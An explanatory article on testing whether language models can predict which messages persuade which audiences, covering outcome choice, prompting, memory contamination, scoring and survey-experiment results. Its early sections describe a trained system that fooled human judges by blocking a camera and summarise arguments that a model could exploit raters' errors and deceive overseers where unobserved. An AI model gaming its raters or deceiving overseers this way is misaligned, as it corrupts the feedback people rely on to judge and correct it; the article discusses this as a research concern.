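# Language models as forecasters of persuasion: which messages will move which audiences

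## What it means to forecast persuasion, and why it bears on AI training

Forecasting persuasion means predicting how much a message will change what people think or do, and which of several messages will change it most. Campaign consultants and advertisers do this for a living. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also asked large language models, which learn by predicting text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make these forecasts. Campaigns care about the results because experiments on people cost money. AI safety researchers care because companies train these models partly on the approval of human judges, and a model that can predict what moves people might win that approval with persuasive answers that don't deserve it.

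Suppose a city wants to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a campaign has two leaflets in favour. Leaflet A is about children's lungs, and leaflet B promises that the money will pay for cheaper buses. Researchers randomly assign residents to read A, B or nothing, then ask everyone whether they support the charge. The sample has equal numbers of drivers and non-drivers, and the researchers count each group's answers separately.

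| | Support, no leaflet | Support after A | Support after B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30% | 31% | 33% | +1 | +3 |
| Non-drivers | 50% | 55% | 51% | +5 | +1 |
| Everyone | 40% | 43% | 42% | +3 | +2 |

The people who read nothing are the control group, and they show what support would have been without a leaflet. A leaflet's persuasive effect is the difference in support between its readers and the control group, in percentage points. The bottom row gives the average effects, 3 points for A and 2 for B. The spread between messages is how much these averages differ, which here is 1 point. With dozens of messages, researchers usually report the spread as a standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical message's effect is from the average effect.

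The audience-specific effect, which statisticians call an interaction effect, is the part that differs between groups. Leaflet A moves non-drivers 4 points more than drivers, while B moves non-drivers 2 points less than drivers. Because these gaps differ, the campaign can microtarget, or match the message to the recipient. Sending B to drivers and A to everyone else gains 4 points on average, instead of 3 from A alone. If both leaflets had moved non-drivers 4 points more, the campaign would know only that non-drivers are easier to move, which wouldn't help it decide who should get which leaflet.

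Suppose someone forecasts the four effects without seeing the table. One common score is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. A forecaster who doubles every true effect gets every size wrong but still scores a perfect 1. A forecaster who knows each message's average effect exactly, but predicts the same effect for drivers and non-drivers, scores about 0.3 by knowing which message is better overall, without knowing anything about how the audiences differ.

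Real effects tend to be smaller than these. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average ad moved vote choice, measured straight after viewing, by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations across ads were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points (the first is the corrected figure from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*). Ads half again as persuasive as the average are therefore common, but the differences are tiny in percentage points and hard to measure. Telling a one-point difference between two leaflets from chance takes about 20,000 readers of each, so a forecaster who could predict the better leaflet would be useful.

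### Forecasting, writing and acting on a forecast

People discussing persuasive AI tend to conflate three abilities. Forecasting is judging which message will work, writing is producing one that does, and acting on a forecast is choosing what to say because of the expected reaction, in order to gain something.

A model can write a moving appeal by imitating good appeals and still be unable to predict which of two drafts will do better. There is a large literature on the first skill, writing, but it doesn't measure the second. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the experiments available by then and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, though results depended heavily on how researchers had set up the model. That average covers older models and doesn't show whether any of them could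 predict which of its messages would persuade people.

A model that can forecast persuasion can use that ability to improve its own messages. If it writes twenty ordinary drafts and picks the best, it becomes a better persuader without becoming a better writer. In a forecasting experiment, however, the model only answers a researcher's question and gains nothing from what people then do. The experiment can show that a model can predict which messages will persuade people, but not whether it would ever use that ability to persuade them.

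### The stages of training

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give it an enormous collection of documents and repeatedly adjust it to assign a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which nobody has yet trained to be helpful or even to answer questions.

In the next stage, general assistant training, the developer trains the base model on examples of instructions being followed well and on human judgements of its answers. This produces an assistant model, the kind the public talks to.

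A few researchers train a model on records of which messages worked, producing an outcome-trained model. A prompted model is a base or assistant model that is given the question without this training. Jung and An (2026) compare the two in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, using the same base model for both. They ask it which of two headlines readers will click (the "asked" condition), then train it on click records from a news site's randomized headline tests and ask again (the "grounded" condition). The trained version does far better. A good score from an outcome-trained model is therefore poor evidence of how well a model can predict without training on outcomes.

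The worry about raters is sometimes put as a worry about what models know "before any feedback training", which strictly describes only base models. Most published tests use assistant models, which have already been trained on human judgements. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), a prominent example, relies mainly on GPT-4, an assistant model from OpenAI. If GPT-4 forecasts well, its skill may come partly from text and partly from the feedback. Assistant training could also make forecasts less accurate. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) lists sycophancy among the known problems of simulating people with assistant models, which tend to give answers that seem helpful whether or not they are accurate.

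Only tests of base models can show how well a model forecasts persuasion before its first round of feedback. But developers train in many rounds, and an assistant model that forecasts well will have that skill going into the next round, regardless of where the skill came from.

### Raters, and the three claims behind the worry

In rough outline, feedback training begins with the model writing two or more answers to the same request, and a rater paid by the developer says which is better. The developer collects many of these judgements and usually trains a second model to imitate them, since people are slow and expensive. Training then rewards the main model for answers that the raters would prefer or the second model would score highly, which makes such answers more likely. The raters' judgement, direct or imitated, is the only check on whether an answer is good, so if a rater prefers a confident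 wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong one is rewarded.

A model exploits its raters when it gains approval through their errors instead of through a better answer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a well-known case that doesn't involve language. A system was trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a simulated claw. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing to the people watching.

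The claw system needed no theory of its judges. It stumbled on something that paid. The worry about language models is that they could do better than stumble, and it comes down to three claims:

1. From text, the model has picked up what moves people.
2. That knowledge is accurate enough to steer by.
3. Training that rewards approval would draw on it.

It is plausible that a model learns something about persuasion from its training text, which includes arguments with the replies they got, advertising manuals, and a great deal of gossip about who was persuaded by what. But text mostly records what people say about persuasion, and that can be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues tested the standard theories about what makes a political ad work (negative tone, emotional appeals, new facts, testimonials) against their 617 ads and found little support for any of them. What helped in one election often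 failed to help in the next. A model that had learned all of these theories perfectly would still forecast poorly. Jung and An report a small example of the same problem, in which their prompted base model favours headlines phrased as questions, although such headlines get fewer clicks.

Researchers can test whether the knowledge is accurate enough by asking the model for a forecast, running the experiment, and comparing the results. Most of what follows is about such tests. How accurate is enough depends on how much the available answers differ in their effect on a rater, how many answers the model can choose from, and whether different raters are persuaded by different things.

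The claim that training would draw on this knowledge has received the most argument but, for a long time, had the least data. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, made an early, full case for it. Human judges make systematic errors, so deceit will sometimes earn more reward than honesty. A model that understands its judges' psychology can work out when it will. Because training favours whatever earns more reward, it pushes the model to act on that understanding. Cotra's scenario assumes a company that races ahead with only the most obvious safety measures, and Cotra considers it very unlikely to happen in that exact form. Ngo and colleagues make a related case in what they describe as a position paper. They say a capable model would know how its supervisors will react to its behaviour, and add that it could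 behave well most of the time and exploit errors only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

Feedback training can produce flattery by trial and error, as it produced the misplaced claw, without any forecasting. Poor forecasts therefore would not prove that raters are safe. But trial and error can only reinforce tricks that the model happens to try and a rater happens to reward. A model with good forecasts could find a trick that no rater has yet rewarded, or use one only on the raters it works on.

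The evidence also fits the question imperfectly, because people in persuasion experiments give their opinion of a policy or a candidate, while a rater gives an opinion of the answer itself. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that liking a message and being moved by it often go together, but that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their minds. Convincing a rater that a false answer is true looks a lot like persuasion, more so than pleasing a rater with a warm tone. In one respect, survey experiments suit raters better than they suit elections. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field than in their surveys, where people answer straight after watching, much as a rater answers straight after reading.

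### Where the tests come from

Campaigns measured persuasive effects long before anyone used machines to predict them. Issenberg (2012), a journalist, describes a March 2008 test in which the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, mailed Ohio members one of three attacks on John McCain. Support for McCain was about 38% among recipients of two of the mailers, much as in the control group. The third mailer quoted a union electrician and navy veteran who granted that McCain was a war hero but denied that he spoke for working families. Support was 32% among its recipients. With about 1,000 interviews per group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size, and the federation went on to use the mailer nationwide.

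Two years later EMILY's List, a Democratic women's group, looked for audience-specific effects by testing two sets of mail on rural independent women in Missouri. Support for its candidate was three points higher among women sent the negative set than in the control group. Analysts then searched for the traits of the women who had been persuaded. Nearly all the gain came from neighbourhoods in one of four income bands, where support rose by more than 10 points. The effect may be real, but the analysts searched for it after the results were in, and Issenberg quotes Avi Feller, then a Harvard graduate student, on how easy it is to keep looking through subgroups until one shows an effect.

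Contests among forecasters developed separately, in economics and psychology. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to predict how hard online workers would press two keys under 15 different incentives and appeals. The academics predicted the amount of effort more accurately than students and online workers did, but ranked the treatments no better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven public health messages on Republicans and Democrats separately, and academics, practitioners and laypeople all expected larger effects than the messages had. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, found that political professionals did barely better than chance on 172 messages, so a model could beat them without forecasting well. Models entered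 such contests at about the same time. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 119 human experts on a single large study.

The other origin of persuasion forecasting is work on simulated survey respondents. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short backstories taken from real survey participants and had it answer as those people might, a method they named silicon sampling. They aimed to reproduce how groups of people answer surveys, and did not test messages meant to change anyone's mind. The method still does this imperfectly. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two versions of it with GPT 5.4, and the results of both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

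That failing matters less for forecasting persuasion, because a message's effect is the difference between support with it and support without it. Suppose a model simulates the drivers of the invented city and puts their support at 40% with no leaflet and 41% after leaflet A. Both figures are ten points too high, but the one-point effect is correct. A model may also reproduce a group's opinions accurately but fail to predict what would shift them.

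Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, moved from surveys to experiments by simulating whole samples of participants and checking whether well-established findings reappeared. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), researchers now commonly give the model a person's age, sex, education and so on, describe one experimental condition, and ask how such a person would respond. Ashokkumar and colleagues did this for 70 survey experiments on Americans and subtracted the simulated control group from each simulated treatment group, as one would with real people. They also had to deal with the possibility that the model's training data might include the results it was supposed to predict, a problem that is especially serious for well-established findings.

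## How to set up a fair test of a model's forecasts

A model can look like a good forecaster without being one if it remembers published results, or if its testers chose an easy outcome or a lenient score. A fair test takes four steps: choosing the outcome, getting the forecast, ruling out that the model remembers the result, and scoring the forecast.

### Step 1: choose the outcome

Researchers test forecasts against five kinds of outcome, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

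| Outcome | What researchers record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change in a randomized survey | Opinions of people who saw a message, compared with a control group | People answer at once, and the change may fade |
| Behaviour in a field trial | Votes, donations or purchases after a randomly assigned message | Effects are small, so trials need very large samples |
| Clicks | How often people open an item under each headline | A click shows interest, which is not agreement |
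| A debater's own report | Which replies the debater credits with a change of mind | There is no control group, and debaters choose what to read |
| Perceived persuasiveness | Ratings of how convincing a message seems | People misjudge what changes minds |

Survey answers may be good enough for ranking messages, even though campaigns care more about votes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message, found that relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So a forecaster who picks the leaflet with the larger effect on attitudes has probably also picked the one with the larger effect on behaviour, even if the effects on attitudes and behaviour differ in size.

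*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models against the results of 276 field experiments in economics. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated questioning, gives the models' accuracy as about 78%. But an economics experiment may vary a price or a rule instead of a message, so that figure doesn't measure how well a model chooses between leaflets.

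Click data is plentiful. It usually comes from a public archive from Upworthy, an American news site that ran tens of thousands of randomized headline tests between 2013 and 2015. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the archive's known defects. Random assignment may have failed in tests from late June 2013 to early January 2014, and editors decided when to stop a test while watching the results, which can make a headline with a lucky lead look like the winner. Jung and An drop the whole suspect period. Reddit votes and video likes are worse because people weren't randomly assigned to see the posts or videos, so a post may be popular because of the hour it went up.

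Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are the easiest outcome to collect and the least trustworthy. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons of two messages with data on both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message rated more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58% of the comparisons, a rate he could not distinguish from chance.

Choosing a leaflet requires a comparison across messages, but the correlations that defenders of ratings cite are across people. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. Suppose residents who like the driving charge find any leaflet for it convincing, and residents who hate it find none convincing. Ratings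 and support will then be closely correlated, even if leaflet A gets the better ratings and leaflet B changes more minds.

A model that does well only when tested against ratings of how persuasive messages seem may be unable to predict which messages persuade people. Predicting those ratings is still relevant to AI training, where raters also judge answers.

### Step 2: get the forecast

One way to get a forecast is the method of Ashokkumar and colleagues, who simulated respondents under each condition and subtracted. Suppose a researcher simulates four residents of the invented city and asks each of them many times about the charge, with leaflet A, leaflet B or nothing. The percentages of yes answers might look like this:

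| Simulated resident | No leaflet | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, 34, two children | 40 | 46 | 44 |
| Driver, 61, retired | 30 | 32 | 36 |
| Non-driver, 27, renting | 62 | 70 | 62 |
| Non-driver, 70, takes the bus | 56 | 60 | 62 |
| Average | 47 | 52 | 51 |

The forecast is +5 points for leaflet A (52 − 47) and +4 for leaflet B (51 − 47). The true effects were +3 and +2, so the forecast is 2 points too high for each leaflet but ranks them correctly. The average forecast for the two drivers is +4 for A and +5 for B, and for the two non-drivers it is +6 for A and +3 for B, so the forecast is also right about which leaflet works better for each group.

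The same four residents appear in every column. This isn't possible in an experiment with people, because someone who has read leaflet A can't respond to leaflet B as if they hadn't. The forecast therefore avoids the chance differences between groups that make human results less precise, but with so few profiles, it depends heavily on which ones the researcher wrote.

It takes less computation to skip the simulated people and ask the model directly for the effect, such as how many points leaflet A will add to support. Lippert and colleagues asked for forecasts of effects in a large study of emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. It was only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, a slightly older model. All of these effects come from one study, so the correlations are weak evidence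 of how well GPT-4 would forecast effects in another.

A campaign choosing between two messages may only want to know which is better. The wording of that question matters because "Which headline would you click on?" asks for the model's own preference, while "Which one did readers click the most?" asks for a forecast about other people. Jung and An prompt the untrained model with the first kind of question and use the second to train one of their outcome-trained versions. Models can also favour an option because of its place in the list. Jung and An put each pair in random order, and for one of their trained models they move every headline through every position. Asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, also helps, because a model that always picks the first option will then score exactly 50%.

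The last method is a panel of personas, a fixed set of invented readers whose scores the researcher averages. Maiorano tested whether this works better than asking about readers in general. Ten personas, loosely based on American social media users of Upworthy's time, each scored every headline three times for how likely they were to click. A generic reader with no profile scored every headline thirty times, so both methods had the same number of scores to average.

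The generic reader did much better than the panel. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panel's favourite headline was the real winner in 39.1% of tests and the generic reader's favourite in 54.8%. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%. Random picks would have been right about 30% of the time in a larger set that Maiorano selected by a looser rule, so the panel was not much better than guessing. For rankings of all the headlines in a test, the average rank correlation was below 0.1 for the panel and about 0.34 for the generic reader. In an earlier run on the larger set, none of six ways of combining the personas' scores did as well as the generic reader.

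The generic reader's advantage in picking winners survived when Maiorano excluded the period of suspect randomization. It reversed on Reddit titles, where the panel's favourite won 40.3% of the time and the generic reader's won 30.2%, but those votes were not randomized and the paper has no record of how that sample was put together. The experiment doesn't show why the personas did worse. They may add useless detail, or these ten may have been poor choices. It does show that a persona method needs to be compared with the same model without personas, because otherwise a mediocre score can be mistaken for a benefit of the personas.

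Researchers also average forecasts over many differently worded prompts. Hullman and colleagues list this among the common repairs for simulations, and warn that such repairs can bring a model's answers closer to people's without guaranteeing anything about the next study. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias. Suppose the wording of the prompt shifts a forecast by about 2 points in a random direction, and the model also overrates every emotional message by 3 points. Averaging 25 independent prompts cuts the random error to 0.4 points (2 divided by the square root of 25), but the forecasts for emotional messages are still 3 points too high.

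### Step 3: rule out memory

Few researchers check whether a model has already seen the results. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, and only one of those studies had tested the model on new scenarios. Checking is hard because the developers of the largest models publish a cut-off date for their training data but not the data itself.

The simplest check is to use outcomes from after the model's training cut-off. The model may still have seen some of the results, since authors often circulate drafts and give talks long before they publish. Unpublished studies are another option. Ashokkumar and colleagues, for example, scored GPT-4 separately on the experiments in their archive that had not been published or posted by its cut-off.

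Hullman and colleagues describe another solution, taken from work by Manning and Horton, that can be used even if the model remembers some cases. The researcher defines a large set of scenarios by combining details, such as the number of players in a game and the money at stake, in every possible way. The researcher then draws scenarios at random, using some to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure accuracy. However much the model has memorized, the score is a fair estimate of its accuracy on that set of scenarios, but not on anything outside it.

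The strongest check is to register the forecasts before the data exist. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues did this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), using a yearly survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who had answered in 2025, giving GPT-4.1 that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. They then asked each one the 22 questions new for 2026. On 8 July 2026, before anyone had answered the new survey, they registered the model, the forecasts and the thresholds for success. Later, 1,161 real residents answered.

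For each question, the researchers had the model forecast the average answer, how much answers would vary, and how far apart various groups would be. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which measures how closely the model's ordering of the 22 questions matched the actual order. They also split the real residents into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed, to gauge how noisy the human results were.

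| Ranking of the questions by | GPT-4.1 against all residents | One half of the residents against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

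Two simple statistical forecasts based on the 2025 answers ranked the averages far worse, with correlations of about 0.2. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have seen those results. Memory doesn't explain the result, though, because the correlation for average answers rose to 0.80 without those ten questions. The figures are rough because there were only 22 questions, and the 95% interval for the 0.71 correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

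The design would work just as well for persuasion. A research team could finalize a set of messages, register a model's forecasts, and then show the messages to people. Bafna and colleagues, however, forecast opinions and habits, and their study had no message or control group.

### Step 4: score the forecasts

Researchers mostly use three scores. Correlation doesn't measure whether the forecasts are the right size. Pair accuracy measures how often the forecaster picks the better of two messages, but it counts a gap of a tenth of a point as much as a gap of five. Average error measures size, but it can be low even when the forecaster has no idea which message is better. Someone who forecasts +2.5 for both of the city's leaflets is off by only half a point on each, while the simulated residents ranked the leaflets correctly but were off by 2 points on each. A test should therefore report one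 score for ranking and one for size.

Forecasts of how effects differ between audiences need their own score. If a model overrates every leaflet by 1 point for drivers and underrates it by 1 point for non-drivers, its forecasts of the average effects will be perfect, but its forecasts of the gap between the groups will be off by 2 points. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation of the same problem in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an estimate based on those labels was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

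All of these scores compare forecasts with measured effects, which contain sampling error. Even a perfect forecaster would miss some of them. The standard correction for correlations is

noise-corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from true differences between messages. Suppose the true effects of many leaflets have a standard deviation of 1 point. If 2,400 people read each leaflet and about 40% of them support the charge, chance alone scatters the measured support by another 1 point. (Error in the control group shifts every leaflet's effect equally, so it doesn't disturb the ranking.) The variance of the measured effects is then 1² + 1² = 2, of which half is real, so the reliability is 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.35 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.5.

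The correction for measurement error becomes unstable when the measurements are unreliable. With a reliability of 0.04, an observed correlation of 0.2 is corrected to 1, and one that is slightly higher by chance is corrected to more than 1, which is impossible. A corrected correlation is hard to judge unless the researchers also report the raw correlation and the reliability.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect forecast of the Baltimore results could score higher than the agreement between the two halves of the sample, which Bafna and colleagues treat as the ceiling. Both halves contain sampling error, and a perfect forecast would contain none. For the employment gap, the halves agree at 0.55. The usual adjustment for the full sample being twice as large, 2 × 0.55 ÷ (1 + 0.55), gives a reliability of 0.71, and a perfect forecast would score about 0.84, the square root of that. GPT-4.1 scored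 0.57, so it has a lot of room to improve. For the gap between conservatives and liberals, a perfect forecast would score around 0.7, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the model's 0.08. These formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, and the agreement between halves on ideology is very uncertain (0.05 to 0.60).

A correlation can also be turned into pair accuracy, which is easier to picture. If forecasts and effects are both normally distributed,

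pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, credits the formula to Dunlap and illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, which have a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

| Correlation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
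|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 67% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 86% |

The leaflet forecaster with a corrected correlation of 0.5 picks the truly better leaflet in a pair 67% of the time, since arcsin(0.5) is π/6 and the pair accuracy is therefore 1/2 + 1/6. Judged against the measured effects, where the correlation is 0.35, the same forecaster would appear to be right only 61% of the time.

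The formula applies to pairs drawn at random, but many studies keep only pairs in which one message clearly beat the other, because otherwise nobody can be sure which answer was right. That reason is sound, but selecting pairs this way makes the task easier. Under the same assumptions, the forecaster who is right on 67% of random pairs is right on about 56% of pairs whose true effects are a third of a point apart, and on about 88% of pairs whose true effects are 2.8 points apart. A test using only pairs with wide gaps would therefore overstate this forecaster's accuracy on random pairs.

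Jung and An use only the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test, and only if the difference is statistically significant. This excludes a third of their test experiments. They also report how often a method picks the winner among all the headlines in a test, which doesn't depend on this filter, but they didn't run the commercial models on that measure. Maiorano's filter is stricter and keeps 190 of 1,695 headline tests. The comparison between the panel and the generic reader is still fair, because both were scored on the same 190 tests, but neither score shows how well the method would do on an ordinary set of headlines.

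### Common faults and how they show

Exaggerated effects are the easiest fault to spot. According to Hullman and colleagues, large replication projects find that the effects models predict correlate with those measured in people but are larger on average. Plotting measured effects against forecast effects then gives a line with a slope below 1. The exaggeration matters little when choosing between two leaflets, but it matters when deciding whether either is worth printing. If forecasts have been about twice the measured effects in past experiments, halving the next forecast is a reasonable fix, as long as those experiments are not part of the test.

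A safer fix is to collect some human data each time. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated answers too unreliable to replace people. They work out how to run an experiment in which the researcher has predictions for every participant but real outcomes for only some. The real outcomes keep the estimate unbiased, and the predictions make it more precise.

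Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In the Baltimore study, the variance of simulated answers averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for real answers. The model had 85% of its residents walking "a few times a week", an answer given by 16% of real residents, and no simulated resident ever rode a bicycle. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents make some answers nearly universal but also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

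The lack of variety in simulated answers can also inflate effects. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers to compare studies that use different scales. The same 0.05 shift on the Baltimore scale would be 0.16 standard deviations among real residents and 0.20 among simulated ones. Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the spread of simulated and human answers in the control group before they look at any effects.

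Simulated audiences can be too uniformly well informed, which may matter especially for persuasion. In a study by Bafna and colleagues, the model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% of real residents said they knew nothing about it. If a leaflet works by telling people something new, a model whose simulated readers already know it could wrongly predict that the leaflet will have no effect.

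A forecast may wrongly change when the researcher rephrases the prompt without changing its meaning, or wrongly stay the same when a small edit transforms the message. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) looked for the second problem by making small edits to 30 moral scenarios. In one, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and people gave this an average rating of −2.9, where negative numbers mean immoral. When the wording was changed to "to shave him", their average rating rose to +0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rating moved only from −3.9 to −3.8. The model also rated closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito almost as immoral as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

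GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current ones may well get the mosquito example right. But drafts of a message often differ by only a few words, so this fault is worth checking for in any model. A tester can reword some prompts without changing their meaning, to check that the forecast stays the same, and change one decisive word in some messages, to check that the forecast changes.

Finally, a model can agree with the human results mostly because both find no effect. If eight of ten messages had no detectable effect, a forecaster who always answers "no effect" agrees with the experiment 80% of the time but can't rank the messages. Predicting effects too often is just as misleading. Hullman and colleagues describe a project by Cui and colleagues that simulated 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects with the right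 direction and statistical significance, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a single model had both figures, a significant result from it would give no information about whether the effect was significant in people. Significance also means little in a simulation because researchers can get more significant results by simulating more people. A test is more informative if it reports the model's hits on real effects separately from its false alarms and checks whether the model can rank the messages that did have an effect.

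## How well models rank messages tested in survey experiments

Most of the evidence comes from a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 people. The original researchers had registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

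The researchers prompted GPT-4 without training it on any outcomes. They had it answer the survey questions as a representative mix of imaginary Americans who had read the same texts as the real participants. They then compared the answers between conditions, as with the four simulated residents of the invented city.

The forecasts were strongly correlated with the measured effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on an earlier version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. By the formula for pair accuracy, a correlation of 0.85 means picking the larger of two effects from anywhere in the archive about 82% of the time.

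Memory doesn't seem to explain the result. If GPT-4 had mostly been recalling results, its score should have dropped on studies it had not seen. But in the preprint, the correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in its training data. The *Nature* paper also found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's cut-off date. The extra 0.05 in the preprint is probably due to which studies happened to be unpublished, since there is no reason to think that unseen studies are easier to predict.

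The researchers also asked people for forecasts. The preprint described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing the human forecasters, but the published *Nature* paper claims only that its accuracy was similar to that of the average of many people's forecasts. According to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote about the paper when it came out, combining the model's forecasts with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone. This implies that GPT-4 and the humans made some different mistakes. For example, if two forecasters each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.5 with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.58 with the truth.

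GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of each message's effect than at ranking the messages. Its forecasts were about twice as large as the real effects, so a message forecast to add 6 points would typically add about 3.

### Why rival messages are harder to rank

Choosing between leaflets A and B is harder than the 0.85 correlation suggests. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which tests models on two vaccination trials, points out that much of the favourable evidence consists of correlations pooled across many studies. A model can raise its pooled correlation by predicting which experiments had large effects and which had tiny ones, or which texts raised support for something and which lowered it. Neither ability helps a campaign choose between two leaflets that both favour the driving charge.

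Here is a forecaster who is always exactly 2 points off, with errors in the same order in both rows (too high, too low, too low, too high):

| | True effects | Forecasts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four messages from unrelated experiments | −6, −2, +2, +6 | −4, −4, 0, +8 | 0.91 |
| Four leaflets for the driving charge | +2, +3, +4, +5 | +4, +1, +2, +7 | 0.49 |

The forecaster is equally accurate in both rows, but the leaflets' true effects are so close together that 2-point errors put two of the six possible pairs in the wrong order. In the first row, the true effects are so far apart that a 2-point error hardly affects the ranking.

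Megastudies are therefore a harder test. These are large experiments that try many messages or other interventions against the same outcome, usually all pushing in the same direction. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. The models' predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main archive, and about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. The preprint, which had only nine megastudies with 346 effects, reported correlations of about 0.47 for those run as surveys and 0.27 for those run as field trials. These correspond to pair accuracies of roughly 66% and 59%.

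GPT-4 could be just as skilled at forecasting megastudies and still drop from 0.85 to 0.47. A forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points scores 0.86 when the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, but 0.47 when it is 1.6. The fall to 0.27 in field trials probably has other causes too. Field trials measure behaviour, which may be harder to predict than opinions, and their effects are small enough for sampling error to hide much of the model's skill.

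The megastudy figure is the relevant one for choosing between rival messages. It also better fits the situation of a model in feedback training, which has several possible answers to the same request. Those answers are all meant to satisfy the same rater, and they are likely to differ much less than 70 unrelated experiments do. The 0.85 is therefore the wrong measure of how well a model could pick the answer that a rater will like.

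A ranking based on a correlation of 0.47 is also less precise than it looks. Hullman and colleagues warn that when people use a model to find the best of many interventions, its ranking is coarser than a list from first to last implies, and that only comparison with human data can show how much coarser. If we again assume normal distributions and GPT-4 ranks ten messages, two neighbours in the middle of the list will have forecasts about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and the higher one will be better about 54% of the time. The top message will be better than the bottom one about 88% of the time. The model can therefore help to discard the worst drafts, but the order of fifth and sixth place is close to meaningless.

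### Whether matching the experts means much

Experts set a low standard for models to beat on political messages. Broockman and colleagues took their 172 messages, on 21 issues, from material that advocates had used, such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), argued for legal cannabis by citing a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans supported it. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions on those issues, which produced 67,215 observations.

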